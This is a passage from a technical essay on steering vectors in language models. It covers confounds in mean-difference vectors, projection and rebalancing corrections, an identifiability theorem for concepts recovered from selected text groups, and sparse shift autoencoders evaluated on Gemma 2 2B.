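The evidence for this diagnosis is only behavioral, because Yuan and Vlachos did not measure the angle between their vector and the direction that separates the two answer words in the model's output. Their text and table also conflict on steering strength. They write that no strength restores the contradictions without ruining the entailments, but the table lists perfect scores on the original benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0 and a collapse only at 1.5, the strength used in the main test. If the table is right, part of the damage comes from steering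 too strongly.

The third and most ordinary confound is that the two groups of texts come from different sources. Researchers often compute a refusal direction by subtracting the mean activation for everyday instructions in one published dataset from the mean for harmful instructions in another. The two datasets differ in style, length and subject as well as harmfulness. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) compares this practice with matched pairs for three reasons a model might decline to answer: an ambiguous question, a question about something it can't know, and a harmful request.

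They built the matched pairs by having a language model replace the decisive phrase in a question with one of the opposite kind. "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" becomes a question about an invented novel, *Starlight Reverie*. "When did the 2006 film Casino Royale come out?" becomes ambiguous without the year. For each of three reasons for declining to answer, they computed one vector from 64 matched pairs and another from 64 separately sourced pairs. They scaled both vectors to the same length and added them to or subtracted them from the activations of Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba. On 128 test pairs per reason, the vectors from separately sourced pairs consistently changed how often the model declined by less than the vectors from matched pairs did, for all three reasons and whether added or subtracted.

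This is what the averaging formula predicts. When all vectors have the same length, a vector that also changes nuisance concepts changes the target less. Scaled to length one, the vector (1.5, 1) raises sentiment by only 0.55 units, compared with one unit for (1, 0). But the result has other possible explanations. The test questions came from the same construction as the matched pairs, which gives the matched-pair vectors an advantage. And with 64 unpaired texts on each side, sampling error alone could account for much of a vector's length. Itai and colleagues had between 377 and 1,199 pairs of each kind available. Repeating the comparison with more of them would help to separate the explanations, because it would reduce sampling error but not a systematic difference between the sources.

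The matched pairs, too, differ in more than harmfulness. Replacing the harmful phrase turns a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock into one for a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan, which keeps the template but changes the subject from burglary to cooking. If the harmful requests mostly concern crime and the harmless ones mostly concern ordinary life, the average difference includes that change of subject.

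### What the corrections assume

A researcher who suspects a confound can try to remove it from the finished vector or change the data. Researchers usually clean a vector by projection, as in the topic experiment. They estimate the nuisance concept's direction and subtract the vector's component along it. The result depends on which of the nuisance concept's two directions they use.

Projecting a₂, the concept direction of language, out of the confounded vector (1.5, 1) gives (0.8, −0.4). This is a multiple of r₁, the reading direction for sentiment. The projection overcorrects, because moving along r₁ lowers language as it raises sentiment.

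Now project out r₂ = (0, 1), the reading direction of language, instead. The result is (1.5, 0), a multiple of a₁, as desired.

The same holds with more concepts. Removing all the nuisance concepts' own directions leaves the target's reading direction, which is at right angles to every one of them. Removing all their reading directions instead leaves the target's concept direction, which changes none of their values. The two procedures agree only if the target's concept direction is at right angles to the others. If it nearly is, the overcorrection is small, which would fit the good score Xenos and colleagues obtained by removing the topic direction.

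That experiment used topic labels, which are often unavailable. Xenos and colleagues propose a method that instead uses texts about many other concepts. It finds directions in which the target concept's texts spread out from the overall mean more than the other concepts' texts do, then keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies along the strongest of these. On the skewed data, the resulting vector scored 0.543 and had a cosine of 0.071 with the topic direction.

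The method assumes that the other concepts' texts vary at least as much in the nuisance concept as the target's texts do. If all the target's texts are in French and all the others are in English, language sets the target apart just as the target concept does, so the method keeps both. The gain on ordinary data is also hard to judge, because the authors tuned two settings for each concept. In three models, adding the projection to the unprojected vector raised AxBench scores by 0.17 to 0.19, but using one setting for all concepts lowered the method's scores by 0.14 to 0.19, nearly the whole gain.

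Yuan and Vlachos suggest projecting the token vectors of the answer words out of the steering vector. Differences between token vectors measure the model's preference between words, so they are reading directions, which are the right kind to remove. However, these differences measure the preference at the final layer, and the steering vector is added at layer 13. The three layers after that could still turn what remains of the steering vector into a preference for "contradiction".

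Rebalancing changes the data so that the nuisance shift averages to zero. If every pair raises both sentiment and language by one unit, adding an equal number of pairs in which sentiment rises and language falls by one unit makes the average difference (1, 0), a change in sentiment alone. This requires no assumption about the angles between concept directions. Making A the desired answer as often as B is an example of rebalancing. But one has to know which concept to balance, and balancing it may leave others uneven.

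Balancing also requires examples of every combination, and some are missing when the confound is complete. To balance the answer words, Yuan and Vlachos would need successes and failures that end in each word. Failures that end in "contradiction" are entailments that the model got wrong, and it got only about 30 of the 11,427 entailments in one test wrong. Yuan and Vlachos also suggest swapping the labels in the templates, which would create the missing combinations, but this works only if the model reasons about the problem in the same way after the swap.

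## Recovering concepts from texts sorted by concept

When a nuisance concept tends to rise along with the target, averaging adds it to the steering vector. Rajendran and colleagues, who argued informally for averaging, also prove a theorem that avoids this problem and needs no pairs. It uses groups of texts, each selected for one or more concepts, and compares their whole distributions rather than just their averages. *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) presents the same theorem along with tests on images.

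### Concepts as conditions on hidden variables

The theorem doesn't start from activations. It assumes that every text x comes from a list of hidden variables h through an unknown function, x = f(h). The list may be very long, and its entries need not mean anything to a person. As in the argument for averaging, a single concept is a reading direction, here called r, and its value for a text is

c = r·h.

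The texts with value b are those whose hidden variables satisfy r·h = b. This condition is affine, meaning the points that satisfy it form a flat slice of the hidden space. Some concepts combine several conditions. For example, the concept of small dark red objects requires a high value for redness and a low value for size.

Rajendran and colleagues assume only that the concepts of interest are linear in some hidden representation h, not that h contains the true causes of the data. Under this weaker assumption, the theorem identifies only the concepts of interest.

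### Selecting texts with noise

Suppose a researcher has a base collection of texts whose hidden variables have the distribution p(h), and wants a group of texts with sentiment b. The researcher reads through the collection and keeps the texts that seem to have that value. These judgments are imprecise, so the theorem models the perceived sentiment as the true value plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the texts that the researcher keeps have the distribution

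p_b(h) ∝ p(h) · exp(−(r·h − b)² / 2σ²).

This is the concept-conditional distribution. If b and σ are both 1, a text with sentiment 0 or 2 is 61 percent as likely to be kept as one with sentiment 1, and a text with sentiment −1 is 14 percent as likely. A group selected for several concepts has one exponential factor for each concept.

Selecting texts for sentiment does not remove its correlations with other concepts. In the two-concept model, suppose sentiment and language are normally distributed in the base collection, with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The group selected for sentiment 1 has an average sentiment of 0.5 and an average language value of 0.25, even though texts were not selected for language. Its mean activation differs from that of the base collection by 0.5a₁ + 0.25a₂ = (0.625, 0.25), which is not a multiple of a₁.

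The ratio of the two distributions does not have this defect. Dividing p_b(h) by p(h) cancels p(h), including all its correlations, and leaves

log [p_b(h) / p(h)] = −(c − b)² / 2σ² + constant.

The right-hand side depends only on sentiment. A researcher can estimate the left-hand side without knowing f by training a classifier to distinguish the group from the base collection and using its log-odds.

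### The assumptions and the result

Suppose there are n concepts, with vectors r₁ to rₙ, and m selected groups. Let M be a table with one row per group and one column per concept. An entry is 1/σ² if the researcher selected that group for that concept, and 0 otherwise. Let B be the same table with each 1/σ² multiplied by the value b used in the selection. The theorem makes five assumptions:

| Assumption | In symbols | What it rules out |
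|---|---|---|
| Injective, smooth mixing | f is injective and differentiable | Two hidden states that produce the same text |
| Distinct concepts | r₁, …, rₙ are linearly independent | A concept that is a weighted sum of the others |
| Gaussian selection noise | Perceived value = r·h + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²) | Other kinds of error in sorting |
| Diverse groups | M has rank n, and some v has vᵀM = 0 with every entry of vᵀB nonzero | A concept for which every group uses the same value |
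| Separable concepts | For every i ≠ j, some group is selected for i but not for j | Concepts that always occur together |

The last condition must hold in both directions. A group of French texts and a group of positive French texts are not enough, because neither is selected for sentiment alone. Rajendran and colleagues give the extreme example of someone who sees only large red objects and so cannot tell redness from size.

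Under these assumptions, the data determine every concept's value for every text, up to the order of the concepts and a scale and shift for each. They determine the vectors r₁ to rₙ only up to an invertible linear map, because h is unobserved and could be described in other coordinates. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) therefore describes the result as identification up to a linear transformation. This ambiguity is milder than the one in the two-concept model, which mixed sentiment with language, because this map changes the coordinates of h without mixing the concepts' values.

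Because the concepts must be linearly independent, n cannot exceed the number of hidden dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) assumes that a model has more concepts than dimensions, in which case their directions must be linearly dependent. The theorem can still apply to a small set of chosen concepts in such a model, but not to all of the model's concepts at once.

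### Why n + 2 datasets are enough

Earlier theorems in causal representation learning recover the entire function f, so they typically require about one intervention for each hidden variable, or about 1,000 datasets for 1,000 variables. Rajendran and colleagues need about seven datasets when recovering only five concepts.

The number of datasets needed doesn't depend on the number of hidden variables, because each group's log-odds involve only the n concept values, however long h is. M needs at least n rows to have rank n. With one more group, M has n + 1 rows of length n, so some weighted combination of the rows is zero. The proof relies on the fact that the same combination of the groups' log-odds has no squared terms. The researcher compares every group against a base collection, which brings the total to n + 2 datasets. Rajendran and colleagues suspect that n + 1 could be enough, though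 they expect a proof to require more advanced algebra. An adapted version of an older proof would require 2n + 1 datasets, or 11 for five concepts.

To use only n + 2 datasets, the researcher must select some groups for several concepts at once. If they select each group for a single concept, squared terms can cancel only between groups for the same concept. Each concept then needs two groups with different values, which again brings the total to 2n + 1 datasets, including the base collection.

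### Two concepts and four datasets

Let c₁ be sentiment and c₂ be language, with higher values of c₂ for French, and let σ = 1. Four datasets satisfy the conditions:

| Dataset | Selected for | Log-odds against the base collection, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Base collection | Nothing | 0 |
| Positive texts | c₁ = 1 | −½c₁² + c₁ |
| French texts | c₂ = 1 | −½c₂² + c₂ |
| Negative English texts | c₁ = −1 and c₂ = −1 | −½c₁² − ½c₂² − c₁ − c₂ |

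If we add the log-odds for the positive texts to those for the French texts and subtract those for the negative English texts, the squares cancel, leaving 2c₁ + 2c₂ plus a constant.

Now suppose that someone proposes a rival description of the same texts, with values c̃₁ and c̃₂, and that it also fits all four datasets. For simplicity, let it use the same noise variance and agree about which groups were selected for which concepts. The data fix the log-odds of every text, so both descriptions must give the same ones. For the positive texts, this means

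(c₁ − 1)² = (c̃₁ − b̃)² + constant,

where b̃ is the sentiment value that the rival description assigns to the group. Differentiating with respect to h turns this quadratic equation into a linear equation for the gradient of c̃₁:

(c₁ − 1)r₁ = (c̃₁ − b̃)∇c̃₁.

The gradient of c̃₁ therefore points along r₁, so c̃₁ = g(c₁) for some function g and does not depend on language. The same argument with the French texts shows that c̃₂ depends only on c₂.

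So far, g could be a curve. The combination without squares rules this out, because the two descriptions must agree on it as well:

2c₁ + 2c₂ = β₁c̃₁ + β₂c̃₂ + constant,

where β₁ and β₂ are fixed numbers. Differentiating with respect to c₁ gives 2 = β₁g′(c₁). So g has the same slope everywhere, which makes c̃₁ a rescaled and shifted copy of c₁. The same holds for language.

This last step works because the positive and negative texts were selected for different sentiment values, 1 and −1. If both groups had the same value, the coefficient of c₁ would be 0 instead of 2, and the equation would give no information about g.

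The general proof is longer because it does not assume that each concept has a group that isolates it, or that the concepts each group was selected for are known. Rajendran and colleagues recover those concepts from how selection changes the distributions.

### Tests on synthetic data

Rajendran and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with known concept values. They drew the hidden variables from a mixture of Gaussian distributions and passed them through a linear or nonlinear function. They then trained a neural network to distinguish each of n + 1 selected groups from the base data. The network's final layer had the same quadratic form as the log-odds in the theorem, which encouraged the layer before it to learn the concept values.

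They scored the learned values in two ways. R² measures how much of the variation in the true values a linear function of the learned values accounts for. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well each learned value matches a single true concept, after reordering and rescaling. Both have a maximum of 1. The table gives averages over five runs:

| Concepts | Hidden variables | Observed variables | Mixing | R² | MCC |
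|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | Linear | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | Nonlinear | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | Linear | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | Nonlinear | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | Linear | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | Nonlinear | 0.94 | 0.87 |

With three or four concepts, R² stays high but the MCC falls to around 0.9. The network recovers the right set of concepts but still mixes them somewhat, and separating them is the point of the theorem. The cause may be limited data or imperfect training. Results were only slightly worse with nonlinear functions than with linear ones, so the unknown function does not seem to be the main difficulty at this scale. But the largest setting has eight hidden variables, while a GPT-2-XL activation has 1,600 numbers.

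### The step to trained models

The theorem describes what a network could learn from training on suitable groups, but language models learn by predicting tokens. Rajendran and colleagues therefore assume, based on earlier experiments, that a pretrained model already represents truthfulness linearly. This amounts to assuming that training has undone f up to a linear map, which the theorem doesn't prove.

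The assumption of injective mixing can only be an idealization for language. A continuous hidden space contains uncountably many points, but there are only countably many finite texts, so no function can give every hidden state its own text.

If we grant that activations are an invertible linear function of h, most of the theorem's difficulty disappears. Take one group selected for sentiment 1 and another selected for sentiment −1 from the same base collection, with σ = 1. The log-odds between them are

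−½(c₁ − 1)² + ½(c₁ + 1)² = 2c₁, plus a constant.

This is a linear function of the activation. A linear probe trained by logistic regression fits a function of this form, so with unlimited data its vector would be a multiple of r₁, the reading direction of sentiment. A correlation between sentiment and language in the base collection would not bias the probe's vector, but the mean difference between the same two groups would still include a language component. So for groups of this kind, the theorem supports training a probe rather than subtracting averages when the goal is to read the concept.

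The result depends on how people sort the texts, though Rajendran and colleagues expect similar theorems to hold for non-Gaussian noise. A greater danger is that the sorting also depends on a second concept. If the person judging sentiment accepts French texts as positive more readily than English ones, the log-odds depend on language too, and the probe's vector moves away from r₁. Taking positive and negative texts from different sources can cause the same problem.

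Rajendran and colleagues looked for the predicted geometry in two versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with their captions. They chose CLIP because each caption in effect selects a group of images, such as all those captioned "a dog". They used logistic regression to learn a vector for each attribute in a set of computer-generated scenes, then computed its values on new images. The values for cubes, cylinders, balls and ellipsoids clustered around separate levels, and the values from the two models were approximately linear functions of each other, as the theorem predicts. This is modest support, since vectors learned from the same labels would tend to agree anyway. Rajendran and colleagues also say that the theory does not explain CLIP's behavior, because CLIP's training objective does not match their setting.

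If training has not made concepts linear, other theorems may still apply. Zheng and colleagues assume neither linear concepts nor Gaussian noise. They compare classes of observations, such as pictures of sharks and turtles, and prove that the concepts found in only one class can be separated from those of the other. If the classes are diverse enough, and the concepts that vary with class are independent once the class is known, they can recover all of these concepts, up to reordering and a separate transformation of each. These transformations may be nonlinear, so the recovered values need not correspond to any fixed direction.

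### Steering matrices

Rajendran and colleagues also tried to improve inference-time intervention, which adds the same steering vector, the mean difference between true and false answers, for every text. They replaced this vector with a steering matrix, which multiplies the current activation to produce the vector to add, so the change can depend on the text.

One can build such a matrix from pairs of answers. Let dᵢ be the difference vector of pair i, and let zᵢ be the activation of its false answer. If we weight each difference vector by the dot product of zᵢ with the current activation z, the sum is

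Σ (zᵢ·z)dᵢ = (Σ dᵢzᵢᵀ)z.

The matrix in parentheses can be computed once and reused. Pairs whose false answers resemble the current text have more influence on the change, whereas an ordinary average weights every pair equally.

The test used LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from 2023, and TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Accuracy was 25.7 percent without steering, 28.8 percent with the mean difference and 29.5 percent with steering matrices. The matrices therefore beat the mean difference by 0.7 percentage points, or about six questions if the scores cover the full benchmark. The standard error of each accuracy is about 1.6 points, although scoring both methods on the same questions makes the comparison more precise than that. Rajendran and colleagues call these experiments preliminary.

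They also recorded two side effects of steering. Cross-entropy measures how poorly the steered model predicts text, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far its next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. These measures matter when gains are this small, because a method can look better just by intervening more strongly.

The experiment compares two ways of using differences between answers, on the assumption that the model represents truthfulness linearly. It does not recover a concept from n + 2 datasets, so we would have learned little about the theorem even from a large gain.

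### Groups compared with pairs

Groups have a practical advantage when a concept is hard to change on its own, like the politician in a news article. A researcher can select existing articles about each politician instead of rewriting any. The adjectives in those articles can still be correlated with the politician, as long as the researcher doesn't use them to select the articles. Rajendran and colleagues note that some concepts, such as psychological traits, cannot be manipulated at all. Groups can also work when f is nonlinear and unknown, whereas subtraction cannot.

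If activations are linear in the concepts, pairs are better for steering than groups, because one clean pair gives the concept direction, while groups give only reading directions. In the two-concept model, a researcher who knows both reading directions can calculate a₁, since it is the only vector with r₁·a₁ = 1 and r₂·a₁ = 0. But in a 1,600-dimensional space, the reading directions for five concepts give only five equations for the 1,600 numbers in the concept direction. The solutions form a 1,595-dimensional set. All of them change the target concept by one unit and leave the other four fixed, but they can differ in their effects on every concept outside the five. Finding the concept direction from groups alone would take 1,600 independent reading directions, and therefore roughly one dataset per dimension, which the theorem was meant to avoid.

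## Recovering concepts from pairs that differ in several unknown ways

Pairs that differ in only one concept take a lot of work to write, and some concepts rarely change alone. Pairs that differ in several ways are much easier to collect. For example, a social media post and a reply to it might share a topic but differ in sentiment, formality and length, and a researcher can collect thousands of such pairs without knowing what changed in any of them. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) developed the sparse shift autoencoder for such pairs in *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts* (later revised as *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*). Under certain assumptions, the method recovers the direction of every concept that varies across the pairs, even if no pair changes only one.

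### How the method works

An autoencoder turns its input into a list of numbers, the code, and then tries to reconstruct the input from the code. In a sparse shift autoencoder, the input is the difference vector d of a pair. The encoder multiplies d by a matrix E to produce the code u = Ed, which has one entry for each varying concept. The decoder holds one vector for each entry, q₁, q₂ and so on, and adds them up in the proportions that the code gives:

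reconstruction = u₁q₁ + u₂q₂ + u₃q₃ + …

(Both steps also add a constant, which I leave out of the formulas.)

Under the linear representation hypothesis, the difference vector has this form, so in the ideal solution each code entry uₖ is the shift δₖ in one concept and each qₖ is that concept's direction aₖ. Training minimizes the average squared reconstruction error over E and the q vectors, subject to a limit β on the average number of nonzero code entries. The q vectors then serve as steering vectors.

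The method Joshi and colleagues run differs from this in two ways. Gradient-based training can't work with a count of nonzero entries, so they limit the average absolute value of the entries instead. A model could meet that limit by shrinking the code and lengthening the q vectors, so they rescale every q to length one after each training step. The theory requires β to equal the true average number of changed concepts, which nobody knows, so they train several models from different random starting points at each setting and choose the setting where the models agree best.

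### The assumptions and the two propositions

The theory makes four assumptions:

| Assumption | In symbols | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Linear representation | z = Ac | A concept whose effect on the activation depends on other concepts |
| Independent directions | The vectors aₖ of the varying concepts are linearly independent | More varying concepts than the activation has dimensions |
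| Spanning shifts | The concept shifts δ span the space of varying concepts | Concepts that always change in the same proportion |
| Support variability | For any varying concepts i ≠ j, some pairs change i but not j, and the sizes of the changes are continuous | Concepts that always change together, and shifts with only a few possible sizes |

The support of a shift is the set of concepts that change. Rajendran and colleagues impose the same condition on i and j, but they apply it to the concepts used to select each group of texts rather than the concepts that change within a pair.

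Proposition 1 concerns training without the limit on nonzero entries. It needs only the first three assumptions and concludes that the q vectors are an invertible mixture of the concept directions:

qₖ = L₁ₖa₁ + L₂ₖa₂ + L₃ₖa₃ + …

Using the concept directions as the q vectors gives an error of zero, so every optimal solution must also have an error of zero. Such a solution reconstructs every difference vector, and the difference vectors span the same space as the concept directions. Since there are exactly as many q vectors as varying concepts, the q vectors must span that space too. But many other sets of vectors span the same space and also give an error of zero. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which data vary most, would recover the space just as well.

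Each steering vector may therefore change several concepts at once, as the sum and difference vectors do in the two-concept model, even when reconstruction is perfect.

Proposition 2 adds the fourth assumption and the limit on nonzero entries, with β set to the true average. L can then have only one nonzero entry in each row and column, so each q vector is a multiple of a single concept direction. Only the order and scale of the directions remain unknown.

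Each entry of the encoder's output also becomes a rescaled shift in one concept, but only when the input is a difference vector made up of varying concepts. When applied to a whole activation, the encoder may also respond to concepts that never change within the pairs, so it doesn't in general supply directions for reading concepts from whole activations.

### Three concepts that never change alone

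Suppose that sentiment (1), language (2) and formality (3) vary, and that every pair changes exactly two of them. The combinations {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} each make up a third of the pairs. No pair changes only one concept, but support variability holds. For example, the {2, 3} pairs change language without changing sentiment. The true description of each pair has two nonzero entries, so β = 2.

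Now consider a rival description with the code entries

u₁ = δ₁ + δ₂, u₂ = δ₂, u₃ = δ₃

and the steering vectors q₁ = a₁, q₂ = a₂ − a₁ and q₃ = a₃. It reconstructs every difference vector perfectly, because

(δ₁ + δ₂)a₁ + δ₂(a₂ − a₁) + δ₃a₃ = δ₁a₁ + δ₂a₂ + δ₃a₃.

Yet q₂ is a poor steering vector for language, since adding it also lowers sentiment. Counting nonzero entries exposes the problem:

| Concepts that change | Example of a true shift | Nonzero entries | Rival code | Nonzero entries |
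|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (1.3, −0.7, 0) | 2 | (0.6, −0.7, 0) | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | (0, 0.9, 0.4) | 2 | (0.9, 0.9, 0.4) | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | (−0.5, 0, 1.1) | 2 | (−0.5, 0, 1.1) | 2 |

The rival solution averages 7/3 nonzero entries per pair, above the limit of 2. An entry that responds to a single concept is nonzero in two thirds of the pairs. An entry that mixes two or three concepts is nonzero in all of them, because every pair changes at least one of any two concepts. A solution with m mixed entries averages 2 + m/3 nonzero entries per pair, so only a solution with no mixed entries meets the limit.

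The general proof, which Joshi and colleagues take from Lachapelle and colleagues, follows the same reasoning. Because the mixture is invertible, one can match each code entry to a different concept that it contains. The entry is nonzero whenever its matched concept changes, unless the shifts cancel exactly, which has probability zero when their sizes are continuous. The average number of nonzero entries is therefore at least the average number of changed concepts. To stay within the limit, an entry must be zero whenever its matched concept stays fixed. If the entry matched to sentiment also contained language, it would be nonzero in pairs that change language but not sentiment. Support variability guarantees that such pairs exist, so the entry can contain only sentiment.

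### Concepts that change together

In *Position*, Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic always changing together. In that case, code entries for sentiment, for topic and for any mixture of the two are nonzero in the same pairs, so counting nonzero entries gives no reason to prefer one description over another. If the sizes of the two shifts vary independently, the data still determine the plane that contains both concept directions, but not the directions themselves. If the shifts keep a fixed ratio, the data determine only a single vector, the same confounded sum that plain averaging returns.

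More often, the dependence runs in only one direction. Suppose that replacing the politician in a news article always changes the adjectives, while other pairs change only the adjectives. The method recovers the adjective direction a₂, but for the politician direction a₁ it could return a₁ − ka₂ for any number k, because the corresponding code has as many nonzero entries as the true one. Recovering a₁ requires some pairs in which the politician changes and the adjectives do not, although these pairs may differ in other ways.

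### Tests with known concepts

Joshi and colleagues first tested the method on artificial shifts that satisfy the assumptions. They drew shifts in 3, 4 or 10 concepts, with up to 2, 3 or 7 respectively changing in each pair, and mixed them with a linear map. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) was 0.999, 0.999 and 0.993. An affine baseline, presumably the same autoencoder without the sparsity limit, scored 0.87, 0.84 and 0.77. So the sparsity limit does what the theory predicts, at least for ten concepts or fewer. The baseline's scores also suggest that a badly mixed solution can still have an MCC of around 0.8.

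They then used final-layer activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Four of their datasets consist of word pairs, with roughly 100 to 200 pairs in each. The numbers in a dataset's name give the number of varying concepts and the most that change in one pair:

- LANG(1,1) translates the names of household objects from English to French.
- GENDER(1,1) has pairs such as "grandpa" and "grandma".
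- BINARY(2,2) changes gender, language or both, each in a third of the pairs.
- CORR(2,1) translates job titles between English and either French or German.

The other four come from existing collections of texts on truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal, and the gender and profession of people in short biographies. GemmaScope is a collection of sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on a large body of text. Joshi and colleagues trained three types of ordinary sparse autoencoder themselves, and the table gives the best of the three scores. The linear probe is the only method here that learns from concept labels.

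| Dataset | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Best of three other autoencoders | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LANG(1,1) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| GENDER(1,1) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| BINARY(2,2) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| CORR(2,1) | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
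| Bias in Bios | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The sparse shift autoencoder beats the other unsupervised methods on every dataset, but its only large lead is on CORR(2,1). Each pair in that dataset changes only one of the two labelled concepts, so the lead is evidence about overlapping concepts rather than about pairs with several changes at once. The two concepts are also an awkward choice, since English⇒French and English⇒German are not causally separable. The paper's printed sample of pairs also includes "headmaster" and "headmistress", which differ in gender, not language.

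BINARY(2,2) is the dataset closest to the intended use, and the method leads GemmaScope by 0.05 on it. Even in that dataset, two thirds of the pairs change a single concept. None of the eight datasets resembles the three-concept example, in which the method has to work without any such pairs.

The large lead also depends on the model. On Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, the sparse shift autoencoder scored 0.71 on CORR(2,1), and an existing sparse autoencoder for that model scored 0.70. On sycophancy the sparse shift autoencoder scored 0.43, the lowest of the six methods.

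With Gemma, the linear probe had a higher MCC than the sparse shift autoencoder on all four text collections, by 0.02 on TruthfulQA and by about 0.3 on sycophancy and refusal. In the last two, the probe can read the labels almost perfectly from the activations, but the unsupervised autoencoder fails to isolate them. Labels are therefore worth using when they are available. However, the MCC only measures how well a method reads a concept. A probe's vector is a direction for reading the concept, so a probe could score 1.00 and still supply a poor steering vector.

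### Transfer and pronouns

Joshi and colleagues measured steering on held-out pairs that differ in one concept, using the cosine between a method's steering vector and the actual difference vector. Methods with a higher MCC generally had a higher cosine, and the sparse shift autoencoder's advantage was largest on BINARY(2,2) and CORR(2,1).

They also tested whether the vectors transfer by learning an English-to-French vector from job titles and applying it to the names of household objects. The sparse shift autoencoder's vectors transferred well, while those of ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines. This is some evidence that the vector represents language rather than something specific to job titles. But both datasets consist of isolated words, so anything that French words generally share, such as how the model splits them into tokens, would transfer too.

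For the pronoun test, Joshi and colleagues took a model trained on the biographies and picked the decoder vector that correlated best with the gender labels. They added this vector to the final-layer activation of Gemma 2 2B while Gemma continued prompts such as "The CEO of the tech startup announced", then counted the male and female pronouns in the generated text. The sparse shift autoencoder's vector made female pronouns outnumber male ones at a strength of 1.0, whereas GemmaScope's vector had to be added at a higher strength to do so.

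Some of the continuations suggest that the vector acts on particular words. At the highest strength, the model continued a sentence about a physicist who "worked late in the laboratory to" with "sheathe the sun in silence", then called the physicist "he" in the next sentence. At strength 1.0, a chief executive "sheathed her knife" in the boardroom. Both verbs begin with "she", so the vector may have raised the score of that token, and the model then completed the word. Two other continuations at the highest strength contain the Japanese word for "she".

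This can happen because, in the softmax formula, adding a vector v to the context vector changes the score of each token y by v·γ(y), whatever the context (ignoring the model's final rescaling of the activation). A vector that favors female pronouns in this way passes the test even if it changes nothing else about how the model represents gender.

### Yes-or-no concepts

Many of the concepts in these tests have only two values. A word in the GENDER dataset is either masculine or feminine, so its shift should always have the same size. The paper's appendix acknowledges that shifts with finitely many possible values violate the fourth assumption, and the consequences can be severe.

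If every changed concept in the three-concept example rises by exactly one unit, the data contain only three distinct difference vectors, a₁ + a₂, a₂ + a₃ and a₁ + a₃. An autoencoder can use these as its q vectors and describe each pair with one nonzero entry, while the true description needs two. Each steering vector in this sparser, mixed solution changes two concepts. The problem remains when concepts can fall as well as rise. If each change is equally likely to be +1 or −1, a code with entries δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃, δ₁ + δ₂ − δ₃ and δ₁ − δ₂ + δ₃ averages 1.5 nonzero entries per pair, which is still below 2.

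A model may represent such concepts by degrees. The step from "actor" to "actress" may be larger than the step from "king" to "queen", which would make the sizes continuous. A little variation is enough for the proposition, but perhaps not for the method, because training limits the sum of the entries' absolute values and not the number of nonzero entries. Suppose the concept directions are perpendicular with length one, and a pair raises sentiment by 1.1 and language by 0.9. The absolute values in the true code add up to 2.0. In the mixed code, with its q vectors rescaled to length one, they add up to about 1.7. Training would therefore favor the mixed code, even though all three of its entries are nonzero.

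Selecting settings by agreement between training runs doesn't guard against this failure, because if the mixed solution is the best one, every run should converge to it.

### Pairs drawn at random

Joshi and colleagues say that one can make pairs by drawing any two texts from a dataset, which would remove the need for paired data. How well this works depends on how often each concept changes.

Suppose each concept changes in a fraction p of the pairs, independently of the others. A code entry for one concept is then nonzero in a fraction p of the pairs, and an entry that mixes two is nonzero in a fraction 2p − p². Mixing raises the fraction from 0.10 to 0.19 when p is 0.1, which the sparsity limit penalizes heavily, but only from 0.95 to 0.9975 when p is 0.95. Two random texts nearly always differ in length, formality and sentiment, so the proposition may hold for concepts like these even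 though the evidence that separates them is very weak.

Random pairs are better suited to concepts that most texts lack, such as a mention of chess, but these concepts are already sparse in single activations. Subtracting makes them harder to recover, because the difference between two random texts contains the concepts of both and so is only about half as sparse as a single activation.

Using random pairs also conflicts with the assumption of independent directions, because every concept varies over enough pairs and there are probably far more concepts than dimensions. Pairs of posts and replies might still meet the assumption if they have enough in common, but pairs of unrelated texts would not.

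### Wider encoders

The propositions require the code to have exactly as many entries as there are varying concepts. Nobody knows that number for ordinary text, so Joshi and colleagues made the code as long as the activation in their language-model experiments. In a separate test, the MCC was 0.99 on all four word datasets and 0.93 on TruthfulQA when the code had the correct number of entries. Making the code as long as the activation lowered the MCC to between 0.69 and 0.76, but raised the cosine similarity between the steering vectors and the true difference vectors.

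Joshi and colleagues call the rise in steering accuracy promising and say it is unclear whether the fall in MCC reflects more mixing. MCC could fall without more mixing if a wide autoencoder splits one concept across several entries. No single entry would then track the concept well, but each entry's q vector could still point close to the concept's direction. A wider code also offers more vectors from which to pick a good match. Either way, the test weakens the paper's case that better identification improves steering, because steering accuracy rose while MCC fell.

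### Ordinary sparse autoencoders

Ordinary sparse autoencoders take single activations as input, not differences between activations. They usually have many more code entries, or features, than the activation has dimensions, and the entries can't be negative. Researchers have used these autoencoders to interpret contrastive steering vectors by feeding the vectors into the encoder and seeing which features become active.

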